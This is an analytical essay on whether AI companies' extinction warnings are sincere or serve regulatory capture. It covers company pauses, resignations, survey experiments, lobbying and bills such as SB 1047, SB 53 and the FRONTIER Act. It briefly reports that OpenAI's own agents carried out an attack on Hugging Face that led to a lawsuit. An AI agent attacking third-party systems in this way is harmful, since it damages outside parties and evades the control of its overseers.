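OpenAI made several sacrifices in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and it later paused training of its most advanced models again. In September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests, a decision the Los Angeles Times also reports. Altman put off the company's share sale, probably until 2027.

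OpenAI's pauses and its delayed share sale followed the attack on Hugging Face, for which California sued the company in November. The pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI's managers took the danger from their own agents seriously, but weak evidence that they believe AI could cause human extinction, since a company that had never heard of that idea might also have paused to prevent further harm or lawsuits. The delayed share sale is even weaker evidence, because a company in the middle of a scandal might get a poor price for its shares.

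Anthropic has also cited its own pauses, and in September it promised outside evaluators permanent access of the kind its employees have. That promise could do the company considerable harm, because the evaluators may find something embarrassing. However, the company said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety, Hindustan Times reports. Safety research may need less computing power than training does, so the figure doesn't prove neglect, but it is lower than one would expect from people who put survival above everything else.

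Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A month earlier, Amodei had written that real danger was getting closer.

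Removing the pledge does not prove that the company was insincere. Amodei has always said that careful developers must stay at the front, and somebody who believes that would see little use in stopping alone while others carried on. But a person who cared mainly about Anthropic's market share would have removed the pledge too. The episode also gives less reason to trust the company's other promises, because it gives up little by making a commitment that it can drop when keeping it becomes burdensome.

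When trading opened on 19 November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that, apart from the embedded evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. The company also told investors in the prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to improve AI. The promise and the prospectus cannot both be a full guide to what Anthropic will do. We will find out which one it meant if a competitor releases a better model while Anthropic is still testing its own.

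Resigning usually costs a person more. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million when he left OpenAI and refused to promise silence. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares had vested, according to NDTV, and two months later the public was bidding for the company's shares. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon, saying that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Benton planned to evaluate AI from outside the company.

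These acts are evidence that Kokotajlo, Coxon and Benton are sincere, but they are not direct evidence about Altman or Amodei, who stayed, and defenders should not count them in the companies' favor. If anything, people who resign in protest are saying that their employer does not act on the danger as it should.

Coxon did say, however, that those who build AI, including his former colleagues, "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over, according to Anderson Morris, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*. He had worked beside them and had just stopped trying to please them, so his testimony is better evidence of their sincerity than anything the company says about itself. An employee at one of the companies told Lovely much the same in private. Reed Albergotti, a technology editor who had spent years judging what companies say about themselves,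 also concluded that Amodei and Jack Clark "aren't faking it".

Replying in the same article by Albergotti, Liron Shapira, who comments on AI safety, agrees that Anthropic's staff are genuinely concerned but thinks the company benefits anyway. He argues that if worried experts are willing to build AI, everyone else concludes that building it must be acceptable. He calls this "tractability washing", meaning that a hard problem looks solvable because a respectable company is working on it. The benefit depends on the staff being sincere, since nobody would be reassured by experts who were only pretending to worry.

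### Frightening headlines and present harms

Kayser-Bril's theory is easier to test than Newport's, because researchers can show people a frightening story and ask what else worries them. Hoes and Gilardi did this in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

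Participants read five short news items about either AI destroying or escaping humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in subject but not in quality of writing. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

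The frightening stories did frighten people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the stories also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen:

| Present harms | Change after existential stories | Likely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, experiment 1 (scale of 5) | +0.18 | No |
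| Capability, experiment 3 (scale of 5) | +0.12 | Possibly |
| Likelihood, experiment 2 (scale of 10) | +0.36 | Possibly |
| Likelihood, experiment 3 (scale of 10) | +0.07 | Yes |
| Impact, experiment 2 (scale of 10) | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact, experiment 3 (scale of 10) | +0.11 | Yes |

The last column adjusts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce a few striking results by chance.

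Only one result favours Kayser-Bril. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten. After the correction, this difference just missed the usual standard for significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran a larger third experiment, partly to check such results, and the difference did not reappear. Participants in every group also still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

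Reading about extinction for a few minutes doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But the experiments can't show what happens after three years of such headlines. They also used online volunteers, who answered straight away.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest another reason to doubt that warnings of extinction draw attention away from everyday worries about AI. They work mostly for groups that want the public to put pressure on AI companies. They argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested such messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, a cynical company that expected people to hear something alarming about AI might prefer warnings of extinction, because those don't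 lead people to organise.

### What legislators have time for

A person filling in a survey can give every danger nine out of ten, but a legislative committee has limited time. If it has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four on extinction, it has six left for everything else, even if its members care about discrimination as much as before. So Hoes and Gilardi's results don't settle what happens in parliaments, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. That review accepts that the experiments count against a simple theory that the warnings distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

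Kayser-Bril's evidence is about which risks were on the agenda. He relies on a 2016 American document and a 2021 European one that, he says, do not include societal collapse among the risks of AI.

He doesn't give the documents' titles. If the American one is the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, his claim is wrong. The report describes the fear that superintelligent machines could escape human control and cause human extinction, though it advises that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. The European document is probably the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, which is organised around uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Extinction would not easily fit into such a list.

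A weaker version of Kayser-Bril's claim survives. Officials knew about the idea in 2016 but set it aside until 2023. That year it reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar*, and in November the British government held a summit on AI safety. This shows that politicians added a subject, but showing deflection would require evidence that they dropped others. A fair test would compare how much space all the AI policy documents from a few governments gave to discrimination, deepfakes, surveillance and extinction in the years before and after May 2023. Even then, a change might be due to ChatGPT rather than the companies' letter.

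Some legislators openly resisted the warnings of catastrophe. A committee of the British House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. The example comes from *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which itself accuses rich countries of using talk of existential risk to attract investment while ignoring people who are suffering now. The example was therefore not chosen to help the companies. Still, the committee's warning suggests that some people saw a danger of distraction.

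Swoboda and colleagues suggest that talk of existential risk is most likely to distract people when it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist yet, and explicitly plays down present harms. Some of what executives said in 2023 came fairly close to meeting the first two conditions. Amodei's essay of September 2026 does not, because it starts from an attack that had already happened and lists cyberattacks and economic disruption alongside loss of control. But that list leaves out data centres, copyright and surveillance by companies, the kind of present harms that Sarah Shoker thinks Silicon Valley would prefer to avoid.

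The American elections of November 2026 were a test of her view. The leading companies warned about AI more loudly than ever that autumn, but according to WGCU, data centres still became one of the main issues of the campaign. Technology shares fell after the vote because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry. If the warnings were meant to distract voters, they worked poorly, though voters might have been even angrier about data centres if Amodei and Altman had kept quiet.

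## What the companies do when binding rules are proposed

David Sacks, Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun think AI companies want laws that hurt their rivals. This claim is easier to check than the effect of a warning on investors, because bills are written down and a company that lobbies over one usually has to take a position.

A company can capture regulation by securing rules that keep out rivals, or by weakening rules that would bind the company itself. Securing strict rules depends on alarm, since legislators rarely impose them against a danger they think is imaginary. A company that wants weaker rules can often do better by reassuring legislators. Kayser-Bril, however, thinks alarm about the distant future helped weaken rules about the present. Unless his theory applies, evidence that a company weakened a rule may be evidence of capture, but it does not show that the company used extinction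 warnings to do it.

### What seventeen outsiders saw

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with people who observe the lobbying closely. Kevin Wei conducted the interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, grant-makers and think-tank researchers, mostly American. None worked for a company that builds general-purpose AI. The study defines capture much as Carpenter and Moss do.

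Most of the interviewees worried about rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation in place of law, and duties placed on the businesses that use a model rather than on its maker. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One thought AI companies were not yet trying to create barriers to entry because they had not yet turned their products into a successful business. Another said such barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer came closer to Sacks's view, saying that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend nothing extra while their competitors have to catch up.

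Wei asked in 17 interviews how companies influence policy. Agenda-setting, which means steering what officials discuss, came up in 15, advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Interviewees mostly heard companies argue against regulation, for example by saying that America must win an arms race with China or that safety rules stifle innovation. Some executives told officials that people who really build AI know there is nothing to fear. So in early 2024 these interviewees saw companies use reassurance at least as much as alarm, which counts against the idea that alarm is the industry's main tool.

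Wei and colleagues note that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. They also doubt the sincerity of some people who accuse others of capture, and cite Andreessen and LeCun among their examples.

Interviews can't show that a company's lobbying changed any particular clause. Wei gave the interviewees a list of methods and asked which were most relevant, so the counts partly depend on what was on the list. The sample was small, and Wei found some interviewees through acquaintances. Wei was a fellow at RAND, a research institute that has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, so the study has a link to the movement it might have criticised. One answer is out of date, because Anthropic now has billions in revenue to protect. Most interviewees did not think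 companies had captured American AI policy, but the country had hardly any AI policy at the time.

### Positions on the main bills

Since then legislators have written some, and the companies have had to choose sides.

| Measure | Main duty | Who must comply and pay | What companies and investors did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of the most powerful general models assess and reduce serious risks | Developers, with the strictest duties presumed above 10^25 training operations | OpenAI lobbied in 2022 against classing general models as high-risk; Mistral sought an exemption; Meta later refused to sign the code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed | Law since 2024 |
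| California SB 1047 | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audit | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it; Anthropic sought changes, then gave cautious support | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Law since 2025 |
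| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | In the final version, large developers above $500 million in revenue | Anthropic worried that an early version could hit small firms; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final one | Signed in 2025 |
| Ten-year federal moratorium | None; it would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws | Nobody | Amodei opposed it; OpenAI and Google had asked the White House to override state AI laws | Senate removed it in 2025 |
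| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Risk disclosure, outside audits, incident reports | Developers above 10^26 operations | An industry association argues for one national standard | Under revision |

None of the three state bills puts its heavy duties on an ordinary start-up. A company that spends $20 million on training a model would have been exempt from SB 1047, and a company with $50 million in revenue is exempt from the main duties of SB 53. These laws do not include the audit in the earlier example that costs a small firm 4% of its revenue. Anthropic's complaint about the early RAISE bill is also evidence against Sacks's charge, because a company trying to hurt start-ups would have kept quiet.

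SB 1047 would have been the best opportunity for a company that wanted a barrier to competitors, because it would have imposed audits, penalties and procedures that the largest developers could afford. Altman had asked the Senate to require licences a year earlier, yet OpenAI opposed the bill and said that the federal government should set the rules. This counts against the theory that OpenAI frightens people in order to get strict regulation. It also weakens the case of OpenAI's defenders, since the company had warned of extinction and then opposed one of the few bills written to prevent a catastrophe.

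Anthropic's record on the bill is mixed. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says the company "waffled". It quotes Amodei's letter of 21 August 2024, which said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added, "we are not certain of this". A month earlier, Anthropic had asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to let the state act mainly after a catastrophe, or when one was imminent. The bill's author accepted much of this. Anthropic therefore helped weaken the bill before supporting it, and preferred liability after a catastrophe to enforcement beforehand. Sacks now accuses it of wanting nearly the opposite, a bargain in which official approval replaces liability.

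### Who gains from fifty sets of rules

The barrier theory fits the dispute over pre-emption better. Pre-emption is the power of a federal law to override state laws. In June 2025, Amodei attacked the ten-year moratorium in the New York Times, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would be better than no rules. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* replied that his position would leave Anthropic with less competition.

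A patchwork of state laws can burden small companies more than large ones, even if each law looks modest. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many of those laws have no revenue threshold. A start-up with eight staff cannot employ a lawyer for every state, as Anthropic can. The association's head, Matt Schruers, made this argument at a debate on 1 December and said that some services might withdraw from states where complying becomes too hard, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

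But large companies have done most of the lobbying for a single standard, which they presumably would not do if the patchwork of state laws were protecting them. In May 2026 the association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. The industry had also lost in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws.

The White House has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced that law before any court ruled, and that a privacy group says the new one drops important safety and testing requirements. xAI was clearly trying to escape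 a rule, but the law it challenged dealt with discrimination and other present harms and had little to do with extinction. Musk has warned of extinction since 2014, and that record did not predict how his company would respond to such a law.

Utah's legislature considered a bill, HB 286, that had the same thresholds as SB 53 and exempted small companies. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died. Sacks was still the White House's AI adviser at the time, and the administration said it wanted to protect small companies.

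### Campaign money

Companies and investors also pay to influence who writes the laws. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political committee called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports a light national standard and opposes stricter state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into committees of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

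On these figures, much more money has gone into resisting strict rules than into winning them. If frontier companies were jointly using fear to get a licensing regime, Brockman would be funding the side opposing it. It is fair to reply that Brockman gave his own money and that OpenAI is not responsible for it, but the gift is still awkward for anyone who says OpenAI's leaders have wanted regulation since 2015.

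Anthropic's $20 million in election spending doesn't show whether the company fears catastrophe or hopes to help write the rules, because either motive would lead it to support candidates who take the risk seriously. Its requests to those people are the useful evidence of its motive.

### The plan to pace the frontier

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei complained that politics moves far too slowly for AI. His accompanying proposals included mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Critics did make that accusation, and the September essay gave them more material for it.

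Amodei wanted evaluators inside each frontier company to check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators station in banks. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

That agreement would raise antitrust problems. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains why an agreement to slow AI development could be one. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without considering their benefits, and judge others by weighing benefits against harms. If a court decided that an agreement to develop AI more slowly was simply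 a limit on output, the safety argument would probably not save it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that cheap engineering was dangerous.

Amodei acknowledged this in a footnote that the law firm quotes, writing that some coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". In the post that Bolt reprints, Sacks answered, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked.

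Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that pauses alone for three months loses $2 billion of business to its rival but saves $1 billion in training costs. That leaves it $1 billion worse off and the rival $2 billion better off. If both pause, neither loses customers and each saves $1 billion. Both would rather pause together than race, but each would do better still by racing while the other pauses, so neither pauses unless something, such as an agreement, binds them both.

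Two companies would face this problem whether they were terrified of extinction or only wanted to spend less on research, so wanting a waiver is not evidence of either motive. Amodei's wording fits both, since he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The agreement's terms would be better evidence. A cartel would want to limit what the companies sell or keep prices up, and would have no reason to stop. An agreement made for safety could restrict only the training of dangerous models and end when a model passes its tests.

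Sacks's advice also has a legal difficulty that he didn't mention. In the same post, he suggested that the two companies could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing with each other not to. Within a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. These statements are thin evidence of a pact, but the suit shows that Amodei did not invent the legal risk.

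Some legislators and smaller technology companies suspect that even a narrow antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. Nicholas Felstead is more sympathetic, arguing in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests and sharing information about dangers. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause in June 2026, he returned to that harder question in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Competitors can share test results without agreeing on how fast to work, so Congress could protect the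 sharing of results and leave agreements on pace illegal.

### Who would watch the companies

Dave Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but still objects to his plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic and that Amodei wants the government to require what his company already does. The former congressional staffer described the same suspicion to Wei.

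Karpf also thinks the comparison with banks fails. Bank supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose ruinous fines, but evaluators who come as guests lack that power. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside the staff for $80,000 will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may not want to annoy a future employer. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, Karpf expects the money to come from the same funders who have invested in Anthropic. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

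The dispute is over METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named. Sacks says it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and some of the funding and family ties behind that remark are real. SE Gyges, a writer whom Karpf quotes, adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free model access and computing credits.

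METR helped publish an unflattering account of the Hugging Face attack, but that account was about OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so it is weak evidence of how METR would treat Anthropic. An equally damaging report on Anthropic would be much better evidence of METR's independence.

Gyges's point about authority is the easiest to address. If the law required every frontier company to admit evaluators, as Amodei proposed in November, Anthropic could not send them away. Such a law would not change where METR's money comes from or who its staff know, so legislators would need separate rules on conflicts of interest. California has considered two bills on this subject. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and an early version gave certified developers a defence against some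 lawsuits over injuries. A company that wanted friendly inspectors and fewer lawsuits would gain much more from that version of SB 813 than from AB 1405.

### Liability and the November plan

Sacks and the Townhall columnist who supports him saw liability as the subject missing in September. Karpf makes a related point from the left, citing Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

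Amodei answered in November, writing that regulation should not exempt companies from civil liability, that the law should apply only to frontier companies, and that states should be free to go further than the federal rules, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also said self-regulation was not enough, because one careless company could endanger the public, and compared the rules he wanted to those for aircraft and medicines. This plan does not fit Karpf's earlier accusation that he wanted the industry to regulate itself.

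As written, these answers remove most of the basis for the barrier theory. The American Conservative had written that onerous rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle", but a new company is not a frontier company. It would be odd for Anthropic to ask that states stay free to regulate if it hoped to control a single federal regulator. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz also reads Amodei as opposing broad pre-emption, though he thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate".

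The liability answer only partly answers Sacks's worry, because even without an exemption, a company could cite a passed test in court. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care, though not as proof. Legislators could address the rest of the worry by specifying in the law that passing a test is no defence.

LeCun's worry about open models also remains unanswered. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that helps design approval rules so costly that generic drugs never reach the market, and it names restrictions on open-source AI as the first part of the plan. A possible example is the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can be used to help build its successor. Anthropic could obey this and still sell the model to everyone else, but if Meta gave away an equally powerful model, it could not control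 what people did with it. Meta would have to delay the release by two or three months if the law made the original developer responsible for all uses, but could release the model at once if each frontier company were responsible only for its own use. A company trying to suppress open models would lobby for the first version, but nobody has yet seen the clause.

In September, Sacks told the companies to slow down without conditions, and Anthropic has since done part of this. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a waiting period before a new frontier model may help to improve the next. The waiting period is 14 days, according to a Reuters report relayed in Parekh's commentary *AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long. He calls Anthropic's measures experiments, not permanent commitments,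 according to Diario TI. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not expect the delay to cost much.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. According to the Associated Press, they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

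An agreement that binds nobody can't keep anyone out of the market, and Meta, which Sacks's supporters see as the main victim of Anthropic's plans, signed it. The more plausible danger is that it delays a law. Several of Wei's interviewees worried about this with earlier voluntary promises, which one of them said "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Amodei's evaluators followed a similar path. Anthropic adopted them on 12 September, the accord recommended similar steps across the industry that month, and by 30 November they were one of his five principles for a law. Whether this open agenda-setting is harmful depends on whether Congress would otherwise have thought of something stricter, such as inspectors employed by the government.

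So far, Amodei and Altman have not used the accord as an excuse to avoid binding rules. Amodei asked for such rules two months after signing, and Altman joined him. Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that companies would endorse broad principles and then soften the bills, but this has not been tested here because Congress has not yet produced a bill on these principles.

### Three measures under the test

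The EU AI Act is the strongest case for capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which asks about the public interest, the shift in policy and its cause. Arguably, the public interest requires the maker of a general model to answer for dangers that only the maker can fix. In 2022 European governments were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, with all the duties that implied. Time magazine reported the following June that OpenAI had sent officials a paper that sought to reassure them rather than alarm them, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The final law does not class general models as high-risk by default, so policy moved in the direction OpenAI wanted, and the paper shows the company's intent. The cause is harder to prove, because Google and Microsoft had argued for much the same thing. France and Germany were also protecting their own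 companies, and two people told Wei and colleagues about Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. The law also gained duties for the largest models that the first draft did not have. Weak capture is therefore plausible but unproven.

SB 53 does not meet the test for regulatory capture as a barrier to competitors. It serves the public's interest in knowing how the largest developers handle catastrophic risks, and it places little burden on companies with revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had to change almost nothing because it already published a safety framework, but OpenAI, Google and Meta had published theirs too. SB 53 is more suspicious as a weakened rule, because it lacks the audit and shutdown requirements of SB 1047, which the industry had fought hard. Governor Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only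 the biggest models and might miss dangerous small ones. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they favoured transparency. A critic would have to show that Newsom vetoed the bill because of the companies' opposition and not for the reason he gave.

The ten-year moratorium on state AI rules was at most a failed attempt at regulatory capture. Several companies said they wanted state rules out of the way, but the Senate voted the moratorium down, so policy did not change.

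Of these three measures, the closest to regulatory capture is one that a company pursued by playing down danger. This weakens the capture charge as Sacks states it, but it weakens the case of the companies' defenders at least as much, because in the same years OpenAI's chief was telling the public that AI might end the world.

### The bill that Congress takes up next

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI. In return for the freeze, the bill would have required audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google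 DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Auditing only the leading companies is a poor way to protect them from start-ups, and they would have benefited more from the freeze on state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Since the Democrats won both houses, Trahan has been rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and she wants new disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps to build AI. If companies that called for binding rules in November lobby to restore the limit on state laws, that will be evidence that they wanted federal law to cap regulation rather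 than set a minimum.

The bill's size threshold matters as much, because it could come to cover start-ups. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. When California wrote SB 1047, a training run of that size cost very roughly $100 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost about $25 million in 2028, and a well-funded start-up could have to pay for the same audits as Anthropic. SB 53 and the Utah bill avoid this by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Amodei has said he wants smaller companies left out, and Anthropic could easily ask Trahan to add the same revenue threshold.
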